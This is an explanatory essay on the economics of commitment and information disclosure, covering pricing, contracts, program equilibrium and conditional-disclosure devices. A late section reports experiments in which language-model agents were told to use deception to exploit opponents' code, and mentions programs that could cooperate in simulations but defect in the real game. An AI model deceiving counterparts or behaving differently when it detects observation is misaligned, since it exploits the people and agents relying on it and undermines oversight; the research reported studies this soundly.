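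## Why would a receiver promise not to use what it learns?

In the shared-plan example, the second charity misses out on the joint purchase because it is free to exploit the plan, so it would gain by giving up that freedom. Suppose it signs a contract to pay a penalty of 3 if it buys the wood alone. Exploiting the plan is then worth only 2 to it, compared with 3 for honouring it, so it will honour the plan. The first charity can work this out, so it shares the plan. The second never pays the penalty and ends up with 3 instead of 0.

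Both charities gain from that contract. But a receiver can also profit from a promise that leaves the discloser worse off.

### The two-day seller

A seller can lose money by remembering its customers. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) shows this with an example it credits to the computer engineer Wei Dai. A seller meets the same customer on two days. Each day the customer wants at most one unit, which cannot be stored for the next day. A unit is worth v to the customer on both days. The seller knows only that v is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and supplying the goods costs the seller nothing.

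Let p be the price on the first day, and let c be the lowest value at which the customer buys at that price. On the second day, the seller uses what it has learned:

- After a purchase, it knows that v is between c and 1. As long as c is at least ½, its best price is c, which every such customer will pay.
- After a refusal, it knows that v is below c, and its best price is c/2.

If a customer whose value is exactly c buys on the first day, they gain c − p that day and nothing on the second. If they refuse, they gain nothing on the first day and c − c/2 = c/2 on the second. The two totals are equal when c = 2p. A first price of 0.3 therefore gives a cutoff of 0.6, and customers with values between 0.3 and 0.6 refuse a price they would accept if there were no second day.

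The seller's expected revenue over the two days is

(1 − c)(c/2 + c) + (c/2)(c/2) = 1.5c − 1.25c²,

which is highest when c is 0.6. The seller therefore charges 0.3 on the first day, then 0.6 after a purchase or 0.3 after a refusal, and expects to earn 0.45. If it could commit to charging 0.5 on both days, half of all customers would buy twice, and it would expect 0.50.

Remembering the customer's first decision costs the seller money only because the customer thinks ahead. If the customer did not, the seller could charge 0.5 on the first day, then 0.5 again after a purchase or 0.25 after a refusal, and would expect to earn about 0.56 in total.

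### What the promise costs the customer

The customer's gain over the two days depends on v:

| Customer's value | Gain with the seller who remembers | Gain with the committed seller |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | v − 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | v − 0.3 | 2v − 1 |
| Above 0.6 | 2v − 0.9 | 2v − 1 |

Averaged over all values of v, the customer gains 0.325 with the seller who remembers and 0.25 with the committed seller. Every customer with a value above 0.3 is worse off with the committed seller, and nobody is better off.

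The commitment protects loyal customers from paying 0.6 on the second day, but that protection is worth nothing to either side. Suppose the seller promises only that it will never raise the price for someone who has bought, and can still cut it after a refusal. It would then charge 0.45 on the first day, and on the second day 0.45 after a purchase or 0.3 after a refusal. Customers with values above 0.6 still pay 0.9 in total, the others pay what they paid before, and the seller still earns 0.45. The seller earns more only if it promises never to cut the price, because a customer who expects no discount tomorrow has no reason to refuse today.

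A promise not to use information therefore also rules out uses that would have helped the discloser. In the shared-plan example, exploiting the plan always hurts the first charity, so a promise not to exploit it does that charity no harm. But if the second charity promised not to use the plan at all, it could not join in buying the wood.

Customers may also want a seller to know something about them so that it can recommend the right product. Ichihashi (2020), in *Online Privacy and Information Disclosure by Consumers*, studies a seller that recommends one of its many products to a consumer. The consumer decides how much data to share before knowing what the products are worth. Ichihashi compares a seller that sets prices after seeing the data with one that commits to prices beforehand.

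Suppose a shop sells two products, and each is worth 2 to the customer with probability 0.4 and 1 otherwise. The customer can share data showing the shop which product suits them better. If the shop has fixed its prices in advance, the customer loses nothing by sharing the data. The better product is worth 2 with probability 1 − 0.6² = 0.64, so the shop expects to earn 1.28 if it charges 2 and 1 if it charges 1. It therefore charges 2, and the customer gains nothing.

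If the shop sets its price after seeing the data, the customer can keep the data private. The shop then has to recommend a product at random. That product is worth 2 to the customer with probability 0.4, so a price of 2 would bring in only 0.8 on average, and the shop charges 1 instead. The customer now gains 0.4 on average, and the shop earns 1 instead of the 1.28 it could have earned. The customer gets a lower price but sometimes ends up with the less suitable product.

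Ichihashi proves that committing never makes the seller worse off or the consumer better off. Under mild conditions, it makes the seller strictly better off and the consumer strictly worse off whenever the consumer can disclose anything about the products' values. He compares the result to a tragedy of the commons. When many customers face the same fixed prices, each one shares data freely because no individual's data can affect the price. But when they all share, the seller's recommendations improve and it charges everyone more. The customers would be better off if they could jointly commit to sharing less, or if a regulator limited what they share.

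Car dealers that refuse to haggle make this kind of commitment. A buyer can describe their tastes to the salesperson without being charged more for it, and the dealer can set a high price because its customers end up with cars that suit them. Ichihashi suggests that the same motive might explain why researchers have found so little personalised pricing online. But he acknowledges that sellers may instead be afraid of angering their customers, and we can't tell which explanation is right from the scarcity of personalised prices alone. His result also applies only when the seller depends on the customer for the data. A seller who already knows what each customer would pay may prefer to keep its prices flexible.

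A discloser who can choose how much to prove may not need a promise from the receiver. *Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing* (Ali, Lewis and Vasserman, 2023) considers a consumer who meets a monopolist once and knows what the product is worth to them, again somewhere between 0 and 1. If the consumer cannot prove anything, the monopolist charges 0.5 and earns an average profit of 1/4, while the consumer gains 1/8 on average.

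Now suppose the consumer can either prove their exact value or say nothing. This option never helps consumers, because the monopolist charges the full value to anyone who proves it. Everyone whose value is above the price for silent customers therefore stays silent, and the monopolist's best price for a group that includes all of them is at least 0.5. The option can also hurt consumers. In another equilibrium, the monopolist assumes that anyone silent has a value of 1, and no consumer gains anything from buying.

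Partial proof works better. If consumers with values below 0.5 can prove it, perhaps with a student card, the monopolist's most profitable price for them is 0.25. Those with values below 0.25 could then prove that and pay 0.125, and so on. When consumers can keep dividing themselves in this way, they all buy, the monopolist's profit rises to 1/3 and the consumer's average gain rises to 1/6. The monopolist makes no promise and charges each group the most profitable price. However, partial proof does not guarantee this benefit, because there is still an equilibrium in which every consumer reveals everything and gains nothing.

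### Hiding ability

Workers can have the same reason to hold back as the two-day seller's customers. If a worker on performance pay produces a lot, the firm may raise the target or cut the rate. Economists call this holding back the ratchet effect. Factories under central planning faced a similar problem, because planners based each year's quota on the previous year's output.

Suppose a firm pays £10 for each unit a worker makes and sells it for £12. Most workers can make 6 units a week and would leave if the firm paid any less. One in ten can make 10 units and would stay even for £5 a unit. If one of these faster workers makes 10 units in the first week, the firm learns who they are and cuts their rate to £5 for the second, so they earn £100 and then £50. If they make only 6 units in the first week and 10 in the second, they earn £60 and then £100, which is £10 more in total for less work.

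The firm gets 16 units from this worker and a profit of £32. If it could commit to keeping the rate unchanged, it would get 20 units and a profit of £40, and the worker would earn £200 instead of £160. Unlike in the two-day seller's case, the promise benefits both sides.

In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011) tested for the ratchet effect in an experiment where firms could not bind themselves for more than one period. The effect was substantial without competition, but labour market competition nearly eliminated it, whether market conditions favoured firms or workers.

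When workers are scarce, competition helps by limiting how far a firm can cut the rate. In the example, the first firm could not cut it to £5 a unit, because another firm would pay more than that to someone it knew could make 10 a week. Competition also helps when jobs are scarce, probably because a worker who holds back risks being replaced by one who does not.

Competition can protect customers too. Ali and colleagues place one firm at each end of a line and a consumer between them. The consumer has to buy from one of the firms, and the more distant one is less convenient. If the consumer cannot disclose anything, both firms charge 2. In one equilibrium with disclosure, a consumer who is close to one firm reveals their position only to the other. The distant firm then cuts its price to its cost, which is 0, to try to win the sale. The nearby firm knows only that the consumer is somewhere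 close, and charges 1. Consumers near the middle reveal their position to both firms. Every consumer pays less than they would without disclosure, even though neither firm has promised anything and consumers can only reveal everything or nothing to each firm.

### Contracts

A receiver that has no competitors needs some other way to make its promise believable. A contract can do this if it makes exploiting worth less than honouring. Suppose the second charity must pay a penalty F if it exploits the plan and a court finds that it did, which happens with probability d. Exploiting is then worth 5 − dF, which is less than the 3 it gets from honouring only if F is greater than 2/d. The penalty must therefore be above 2 if courts find every breach, and above 8 if they find only one in four.

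Schlegel and Sun point out that the parties to a confidentiality agreement must pay to monitor it and to go to court if someone breaks it, and that contracts leave some cases unspecified. The penalty in the woodland example works only if a court can tell whether the second charity used the plan, which may be hard if the charity could have found out about the sale for itself.

A contract with the customer may not bind the two-day seller. Suppose the contract sets a price of 0.5 on both days, and the customer refuses to buy on the first. The seller now believes that v is below 0.5 and would like to cut the price to 0.25. The customer would like this too, so they can agree to cancel the contract. A customer with a value of 0.6 who expects this will refuse on the first day, because buying once at 0.25 is worth 0.35 and buying twice at 0.5 is worth only 0.2. The seller therefore needs a precommitment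 that the customer can't release it from, such as one posted price for everybody, which makes it expensive to give one customer a discount.

### Repeated dealing

The second charity may also honour the plan because it wants to hear about the next one. Suppose the first charity finds a new plan every year. It shares each plan as long as the second has honoured all the earlier ones, and never shares again after a breach. Let w be the weight that the second charity gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's. Honouring every plan is worth

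3 + 3w + 3w² + … = 3/(1 − w),

while exploiting this year's plan is worth 5 now and nothing afterwards. Honouring is at least as good when 3/(1 − w) ≥ 5, which means that w must be at least 0.4.

The weight w depends on both the charity's patience and the chance that there will be another plan. If each plan has a 40 per cent chance of being followed by another, w is only 0.4 even for a charity that cares about next year as much as this one.

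The threshold rises when a breach is more tempting or less costly:

- If exploiting is worth 30 instead of 5, w must be at least 0.9. A receiver with a good record on ordinary plans may therefore still exploit an exceptional one.
- If the first charity discovers only one breach in four, w must be at least 8/11, or about 0.73.
- If the first charity forgives a breach after one year of silence, w must be at least 2/3.

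Repeated dealing also fails if both sides know which plan will be the last. The second charity will exploit that one, so the first will not share it. The second then has nothing to lose by exploiting the plan before it, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier plan, back to the first year.

Even when w is well above 0.4, cooperation is not certain. If the first charity expects its plans to be exploited, it never shares them, and the second never gets the chance to show that it would not exploit them. *Dynamic Privacy Choices* (Ichihashi, 2023) finds that expectations matter in a similar way in a model of a platform that collects data from its users over time. A platform with only weak power to commit may do as well as one with full power, or it may fail to collect any data, depending on how much privacy its users expect in future. A platform with full power to commit gradually reduces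 its users' privacy, and in the long run they receive low payoffs but remain very active.

### Whether the other side can see the commitment

The discloser may also misread the receiver's commitment. Kyle Bagwell's *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) showed that even slight noise in observing the first mover's choice can eliminate the advantage of moving first.

The shared-plan example shows how this can happen. Suppose the second charity first decides whether to bind itself to honour the plan. The first charity then sees a signal, "bound" or "unbound", which is right 99 per cent of the time, and decides whether to share.

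If both charities were certain that the second would bind itself, the first would treat a signal of "unbound" as one of the rare mistakes and share anyway. The second could then remain unbound, hear the plan, and get 5 instead of 3, so that certainty could not last. If both are certain that the second will not bind itself, the first treats a signal of "bound" as a mistake and stays silent. The second then gains nothing by binding itself, so this belief can last. When each charity's behaviour is predictable in this way, the only equilibrium is silence, even though the signal is almost always right.

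Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on considering only pure strategies, in which players do not choose at random. If the charities can randomise, there is another equilibrium:

- The second charity binds itself with probability 132/133, or about 99.2 per cent.
- The first charity always shares after a signal of "bound", and shares about 59 per cent of the time after "unbound".

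Because the second charity very rarely stays unbound, the first can no longer dismiss an "unbound" signal as a mistake. After seeing one, it puts the probability that the second is bound at 4/7, which makes sharing and staying silent equally good for the first. Because the first charity shares less often after that signal, the second does equally well whether or not it binds itself. The second expects about 2.99 either way, almost as much as it would get if the signal were perfect.

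The two results are compatible, because the equilibrium with silence still exists alongside this one. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, reach a similar conclusion for games with more players. Even a little noise may eliminate a pure equilibrium of the game without noise, but in almost all games at least one of the original outcomes remains approximately achievable in equilibrium. A commitment can therefore keep its value despite noise, but the second charity still depends on the first expecting it to commit.

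The result also depends on which mistakes are possible. Suppose the second charity can prove its commitment with a document that nobody can forge, but that fails to arrive one time in a hundred. If the document arrives, the first charity knows that the second is bound, so it shares its information regardless of what it believed before. Silence is no longer an equilibrium, because the second charity could end it by binding itself and sending the document. The randomising equilibrium remains, with almost the same probabilities as before.

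## Can agents disclose only to those who have committed to terms?

The second charity can get the plan by committing to the terms first, as long as the first charity can see that it has. When both sides hold secrets, or either could break its word, each may want the other to go first, and so would like to commit only on condition that the other does too. Computer programs make this possible because two programs can read each other's code before either acts.

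### Programs that read each other

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With one common set of payoffs, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1.

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) let the players submit computer programs that choose for them. Suppose both submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. The two copies cooperate and each player gets 3. If a player submits anything else, the other program defects and that player gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium, a Nash equilibrium in which the players choose programs. This approach relies on John von Neumann's observation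 that a computer can treat a program both as instructions to run and as a file to compare with other files. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in *Program equilibrium*, trace the concept to a 1988 paper by Howard.

The same method works for the two charities. If the first charity's program shares the plan only when the second's program honours it, the second charity gets 3 by submitting a program that does so and 0 by submitting any other. The first charity can then rule out a breach before it shares anything, whereas a contract would need a court to detect one afterwards.

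Tennenholtz also proved that program equilibria can produce any outcome in which the players choose their actions independently and each gets at least its threat point. A player's threat point is the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it responds as well as it can, which is 1 in the prisoner's dilemma. In these equilibria, each program contains a punishment for each player and carries it out if that player's program differs from its own. Game theorists call such results folk theorems, after a similar one for repeated games.

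### Commitment devices

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) extended the idea from programs to commitment devices of any kind, including contracts, advertisements and hired agents. It also shows that conditional commitments can be incompatible. In its example, two retailers each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of selling prices fits both advertisements, because each price would have to be $50 below the other.

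Their solution is to make each device respond to the other device rather than to the action it produces. For example, if two retailers each post a price of $500 and advertise that they will undercut the other's posted price by $50, both sell at $450.

In another of their examples, a divorcing couple faces a prisoner's dilemma, and each spouse can hire a lawyer. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible lawyers cooperate with each other and are aggressive towards everyone else. If the lawyers know each other's types, neither spouse can do better than hiring a flexible one, and when both do, the lawyers cooperate.

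Commitment devices can also coordinate random choices. Suppose two players each choose to fight or give way. If both fight, each gets 2. If one gives way, the fighter gets 10 and the other gets 0, and if both give way they get nothing. If they tossed a fair coin to decide who gives way, each would get 5 on average. If they randomise independently with the same probabilities, each can average at most 3.125, by fighting five times in eight. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose that each player's device supply a number between 0 and 1. The devices add the two numbers, and the fractional part of the sum decides who gives way. If one player picks their number at random, the other cannot influence the result, so the players don't need a mediator.

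A player's choice of device can itself reveal information. Kalai and colleagues imagine a treasure buried in one of three places. Two players live at two of these places, and each knows only whether the treasure is at their own home. They cannot talk, and both must go to the right place to dig. Without devices they can succeed at most two times in three, but with devices they always succeed. A player with the treasure at home picks a "stubborn" device, which keeps the player there. A player without it picks a "flexible" device, which sends the player to the other's home if the other device is stubborn and to the third place if it is flexible. These players want to share what they know, but a player with a secret could reveal it in the same way by choosing a device.

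Forges (2013), in *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment*, extended the analysis to games in which players have private information. She found that an equilibrium must then be incentive compatible, meaning that no type can gain by imitating another type. Players in her model cannot prove their types, so the arrangement has to make telling the truth worthwhile.

### The strong country that refuses inspection

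DiGiovanni and Clifton asked what happens if players can prove their types but disclose them only to players who have made suitable commitments. In their main example, adapted from a model by Slantchev and Tarar, two countries dispute a territory worth 1 to each. Country 1 proposes a split, and country 2 either accepts it or goes to war. The winner takes the whole territory, and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. Country 2 wins with probability 0.3 if its army is weak and 0.7 if it is strong. Country 2 knows whether its army is weak, while country 1 thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that it is.

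War is worth 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to a weak country 2 and 0.6 to a strong one. Country 1 therefore has two sensible offers:

- If it offers 0.2, a weak country 2 accepts and a strong one fights. Country 1 expects 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62.
- If it offers 0.6, country 2 accepts whatever its strength, and country 1 keeps 0.4.

Country 1 makes the low offer and fights whenever country 2 is strong. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022), an earlier version of their paper, gives the general condition for this. With these numbers, the low offer is better whenever the probability that country 2 is strong is below 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds.

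A war reduces the two countries' combined payoff by 0.2, so a strong country 2 would like to prove its strength and receive 0.6 peacefully. If inspectors could see only its strength, it would admit them, and country 1 would infer from a refusal that country 2 was weak. But inspectors would also see the location of a weak point in country 2's defences. Without an inspection, country 1 knows only that the weak point is in one of two equally likely places.

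Suppose that if country 1 launches a sneak attack on country 2's weak point, it gains 0.2 and country 2 loses 0.2, but if it attacks the wrong place, it loses 0.3. Without an inspection, country 1 would lose 0.05 on average by attacking, so it doesn't attack. After an inspection, it would offer a strong country 2 a share of 0.6 and then attack the weak point, leaving country 2 with 0.4. A strong country 2 refuses inspection because it can get 0.6 by fighting.

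Now suppose country 1 could bind itself before the inspection, promising never to attack the weak point and to give country 2 a share of 0.65 if it proves strong or 0.25 if it proves weak. A strong country 2 prefers 0.65 to the 0.6 it expects from war, and country 1 prefers the remaining 0.35 to the 0.2 it expects from fighting a strong opponent. All the payoffs improve on those without inspection:

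| | Country 1, on average | Country 2 if weak | Country 2 if strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inspection | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Inspection without terms | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| Inspection under the agreed terms | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.65 |

Forges's devices could not produce the agreed terms, because if country 2 were weak, it would claim to be strong and receive 0.65 instead of 0.25. Inspection prevents this lie, and country 2 can safely allow inspection because country 1 has committed to the terms.

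If country 2 could prove its strength without exposing the weak point, it would not need the commitment. But being able to choose how much to prove is not always enough. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe a village whose warriors are stronger the higher they camp on a mountain. The village can prove as much or as little about their position as it likes. In one equilibrium, it reveals their position only if they are strong enough, because revealing a low camp would lead enemy paratroopers to land near the village. Otherwise it stays silent and the two sides fight.

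### A device in two parts

Each commitment device in DiGiovanni and Clifton's model has two parts. The disclosure function determines which other players learn the player's type, based on the other players' devices. The response function determines the player's action, based on the other players' devices, anything they have disclosed and a shared random signal. All players submit their devices at the same time, after learning their own types. The devices then carry out the disclosures, followed by the actions.

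In the war example, country 2's disclosure function admits inspectors only if country 1 has submitted the agreed device. If country 1 has done so, country 2's response function accepts the agreed share. Otherwise, it rejects every offer. Country 1's response function offers 0.65 or 0.25, depending on what the inspectors find, and does not exploit the weak point. If country 2 has submitted any other device, country 1 offers nothing.

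Neither country gains by submitting a different device. If country 1 does so, it sees nothing and every offer fails, so it expects 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.48 from war, compared with 0.63 under the agreement. If country 2 does so, it has to fight and gets 0.2 or 0.6 instead of 0.25 or 0.65.

Under DiGiovanni and Clifton's folk theorem, the payoffs players can reach in equilibrium are exactly those that are feasible and interim individually rational. A payoff is feasible if some plan of action, which may use the shared random signal, can produce it. It is interim individually rational if the other players have a punishment that would leave no type of the player, knowing only its own type, better off than the agreement does. The same punishment has to work against every type, because the others may not know which type they are punishing.

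The proof has three steps:

1. If everyone submits the agreed device, all the disclosure functions reveal their owners' types. The players therefore have the information they need to carry out the plan.
2. If one player submits a different device, the others still disclose their types to one another, so they can coordinate the punishment. They disclose nothing to the deviator.
3. The deviator then gets no more than the punishment allows. By interim individual rationality, this is no more than it would have received under the agreement.

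The converse also holds. A player can always submit a device that ignores the others and makes its own best choice, so no equilibrium can give any type less than this minimum.

This minimum can be lower than what a player would get if nobody had devices. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's version of the war example, country 2 gets a share equal to its chance of winning, 0.7 or 0.3. Country 1 then expects 0.58, less than the 0.62 it would expect from making the low offer without devices. It still has no reason to deviate, because country 2's device would respond by rejecting every offer, leaving country 1 with 0.48. The theorem shows which agreements can hold once the devices are in place, but not whether every player would want the devices.

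It also leaves out anyone outside the game. DiGiovanni and Clifton consider an auction, taken from Kovenock, Morath and Münster, in which two firms bid for a prize and both pay their bids. Each firm values the prize between 0 and 1. If neither discloses its value, a firm that values the prize at 0.6 bids 0.18 and expects to gain 0.18. With conditional disclosure, the firms can compare values, and the one with the higher value can win with a tiny bid while the other bids nothing. The same firm now expects to gain almost 0.36. If the bids are payments to a seller, the seller loses most of what the firms gain.

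### Why the deviator must stay uninformed

A simpler policy, disclosing to everyone and punishing deviators afterwards, can make deviation profitable. Suppose country 2 always admits inspectors and then rejects every offer if country 1 has not submitted the agreed device. Country 1 can deviate, see the weak point, and add 0.2 from a sneak attack to the 0.48 it expects from war. Its total of 0.68 is more than the 0.63 it gets by keeping to the agreement.

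By Good's theorem, a deviator that learns the other players' types before responding to a given punishment expects a payoff at least as high as one that does not. But interim individual rationality guarantees only that the agreement is at least as good as what an uninformed deviator can expect. Michael Peters and Balázs Szentes had earlier studied devices that disclose unconditionally. DiGiovanni and Clifton point out that unconditional disclosure leaves the punishing players open to exploitation, so these devices can sustain fewer agreements.

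### Programs that simulate each other

The devices in this proof respond only to exact copies of the agreed devices, as Tennenholtz's program does. If two programmers write the same rule slightly differently, each program will treat the other as a deviator. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle" in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*.

One way around this is for a program to search for a proof of how the other will behave. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, describe a program that cooperates only if it finds a proof, below some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. Andrew Critch and colleagues showed that two copies of this program cooperate if the maximum length is large enough, even though each must first find a proof about the other.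 A defector cannot exploit such a program as long as the proof system never proves anything false.

Another way is to simulate the other program. If both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and they never finish. Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) avoids this endless loop with a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. The chain of simulations is then certain to end, and two such programs always cooperate. If ε is 1 per cent, a player who always defects against this program gets 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.04 on average, far below the 3 available from cooperating.

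DiGiovanni and Clifton adapted this program to private information, treating "disclose your type and follow the plan" as cooperation. Their version is more complicated because a program cannot follow the plan until it has the other players' types, and because the number of simulations multiplies at each level. They therefore give the programs a new shared random number at each level of simulation, so that all of them cooperate unconditionally at the same point. The programs cannot detect which level they are on, because a program that could might cooperate in simulations and defect in the real game.

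When every player uses this program, they follow the plan with certainty. When one deviates, the others occasionally fail to punish it, because their programs happen to cooperate unconditionally. The result is therefore only an approximate equilibrium, in which a player may gain a little by deviating, but no more than

δ = M × (1/(1 − ε)² − 1),

where M is the highest payoff any player can get in the game. If M is 1 and ε is 1 per cent, δ is about 0.02. Reducing ε makes the error smaller but the simulations longer. They are sure to stop only when two successive levels both cooperate unconditionally, which takes about 10,000 levels on average when ε is 1 per cent and about a million when it is 0.1 per cent.

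The program can also make the opposite mistake. It sometimes stops simulating another program early to avoid an endless simulation, so it occasionally punishes a player who would have cooperated.

### How far the assumptions hold

DiGiovanni and Clifton describe their framework as an idealised standard that neither human institutions nor the AI systems of the time could meet. The framework requires players to be able to prove their types. The first charity can do this with the owner's letter, but a charity that wanted to prove it knew of no other woodland for sale would have no evidence to show. Where proof is impossible, Forges's model applies and the players can reach only incentive compatible agreements.

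Each player must also know that the device it has inspected is the one that will act. Reading a program's text does not protect a player if the program's owner can run a different one afterwards. And the device must carry out punishments even when its owner would rather cancel them. If country 1 deviates and offers 0.5, a weak country 2 would prefer to accept, since war is worth only 0.2 to it. If country 2 can override its device at that point, country 1 has less to fear from deviating.

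Inspecting a program can also reveal the information that the program is supposed to protect. If country 2's program contains the location of its weak point, country 1 can find it by reading the code, without accepting any terms. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest separating the code for a player's strategy from the code that holds its private information. Alternatively, copies of the agents could inspect each other inside a secure box that deletes its contents if the copies try to send out anything a device has refused to disclose.

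The theorem assumes that the players start with the same probabilities, which all of them know. This matters because the punishment depends on how little the deviator knows. Suppose that country 1 is 95 per cent sure where the weak point is, thanks to a spy, while country 2 still believes that country 1 has no idea. An attack is now worth 0.95 × 0.2 − 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.175 to country 1, so it can expect 0.655 by deviating. This is more than the agreement offers, and country 2 does not know that its punishment has become too weak.

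Even if all these conditions hold, the players still have to agree on which devices to use. Country 1 and a strong country 2 both do better than war with any split that gives country 2 more than 0.6 and less than 0.8. If country 2 submits a device for a share of 0.75 and country 1 submits one for 0.65, each device treats the other as a deviator and they go to war. Kalai and colleagues compare this to an estate agent's office with many possible contracts, where a sale goes through only if the buyer and the seller sign the same one. They expect that non-binding talks beforehand would usually solve the problem. Talks may fail if each side insists on the terms that favour it or tries to commit first.

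Finally, a program may be able to get only part of the information it needs about another. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a set of probabilities about which program it faces, instead of the other program's text. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, equilibria could sustain more cooperation when programs had more information about each other.

The shared-plan example shows how much error a discloser can tolerate. Suppose the first charity's program always recognises a receiver that will honour the plan, but mistakes an exploiting receiver for an honouring one with probability m. A receiver then expects 5m from submitting an exploiting program and 3 from submitting an honouring one, so it gains from exploiting only if m is above 0.6. The first charity can therefore deter exploitation even if its program makes this mistake fairly often, provided that the receiver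 cannot make its own program unusually easy to misread.

### Language models as readers and writers of programs

Until recently, researchers studied these games almost entirely in theory, with a few programs written by hand. Language models can now write and read such programs. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models to approximately interpret another agent's code, which would make program equilibrium more practical.

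Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well language models can predict a program's behaviour from its code. They took 239 programs that play the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked each model whether a given program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names, and 84 per cent when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Models were less accurate on programs that made random choices.

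Newer models may well do better. But an error rate of 12 or 16 per cent on ordinary code is weak evidence about m, the chance of being fooled by an opponent, because the people who wrote these programs were not trying to mislead a reader, as a receiver that wanted to exploit a plan would be.

In a second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each pair played ten matches of ten rounds, and before each new match the agents could read the code their opponent had used in the previous one. The researchers told some agents simply to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to use deception where it helped. The games were the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a game in which two players collect coins on a grid and can gain by taking each other's coins.

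The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents more often, but did not do much better than them. Agents told to avoid deception did a little worse than the others. The researchers then used the average payoffs to simulate a population in which successful types become more common. In the coin game, the agents that simply maximised their payoff took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, and so was a population of deceptive ones.

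It is unclear how much of the cooperation came from reading code. The agents' programs inspected the opponent's code most in the first match and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma they increasingly relied on simple rules that respond to the opponent's past moves. Such rules can sustain cooperation in repeated games even when players can't read each other's programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also cite an earlier study in which reinforcement-learning agents that could see each other's workings did not learn to cooperate.

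The agents in these experiments could also rewrite their programs after each match, and none had private information to protect. The experiments therefore test whether language models can understand and respond to one another's commitments, but not whether they would disclose a secret only to an agent that had accepted their terms.

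## Can a receiver be made to forget what it was shown?

Suppose the first charity wants to sell its plan instead of sharing it. The second charity will not pay before reading the plan, because it may be worthless. This problem is known as Arrow's paradox. Arrow (1962) observed in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* that the value of information to a purchaser "is not known until he has the information", and by then he has acquired it for nothing.

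A buyer who has been shown an idea cannot hand it back like a coat he has tried on. *NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of John Harrison, the English clockmaker whose marine chronometer solved the problem of finding longitude at sea. After he revealed it to claim a reward, officials kept changing the conditions, and he waited about forty years for his money.

Arrow noted that a buyer who cannot inspect information may offer the average value of information of that kind. Suppose equal numbers of plans are worth 2, 6 and 10 to a buyer, and an owner can earn 70 per cent of a plan's value without selling it. Buyers offer the average, 6, so owners of the best plans, who can earn 7 alone, do not sell. Buyers then offer 4, the average value of the remaining plans. Owners of the plans worth 6 can earn 4.2 alone, so they do not sell either, which leaves only the worst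 plans on sale.

Legal rights solve only part of the problem because, as Arrow pointed out, using information in a product reveals some of it, employees carry it to other firms, and similar items of information are hard to tell apart.

### How sellers have coped

An inventor with no legal rights can still earn something by threatening to tell a competitor. Suppose an invention is worth £100,000 to a firm if only that firm has it, and £30,000 to each of two firms if both have it. The inventor shows it to one firm, which could now use it without paying. But the inventor could still tell the rival, which would gain the rival £30,000 and cost the first firm £70,000. The first firm is therefore better off paying the inventor a little over £30,000, on condition that the rival never learns of the invention. Anton and Yao (1994), in *Expropriation and Inventions*, found that even an inventor with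 little wealth can expect a sizable share of an invention's market value.

An inventor can also reveal part of an idea to show how good the rest is. In *The Sale of Ideas* (Anton and Yao, 2002), two firms are trying to develop the same product. Suppose each has a 20 per cent chance of succeeding without help, and earns £100 million if it alone succeeds and nothing otherwise. An inventor's know-how would raise a firm's chance to 60 per cent, and the inventor has £10 million to stake.

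In equilibrium, the inventor gives both firms enough know-how to raise their chances to 40 per cent, and they bid for the rest. The winner promises to pay the inventor about £73 million if it earns the £100 million, and takes the £10 million stake if it earns nothing. The inventor expects to gain £20 million, half of what the know-how would bring if property rights were secure.

The firms can trust this signal because an inventor gains nothing by bluffing. An inventor whose know-how could raise a firm's chances to only 40 per cent could reveal all of it and win the same contract, but would be more likely to lose the stake. Its expected gain would be £10 million, the same as if it revealed the amount appropriate to its own idea. An inventor with less to stake has to reveal more. With a stake of £5 million, the inventor in the example would have to reveal enough to raise both firms' chances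 to 50 per cent, and its expected gain would be only £10 million.

*Markets for Partially Contractible Knowledge* (Anton and Yao, 2005) shows that when the law protects only part of an inventor's know-how, the inventor earns more by selling that part first than by selling both parts together.

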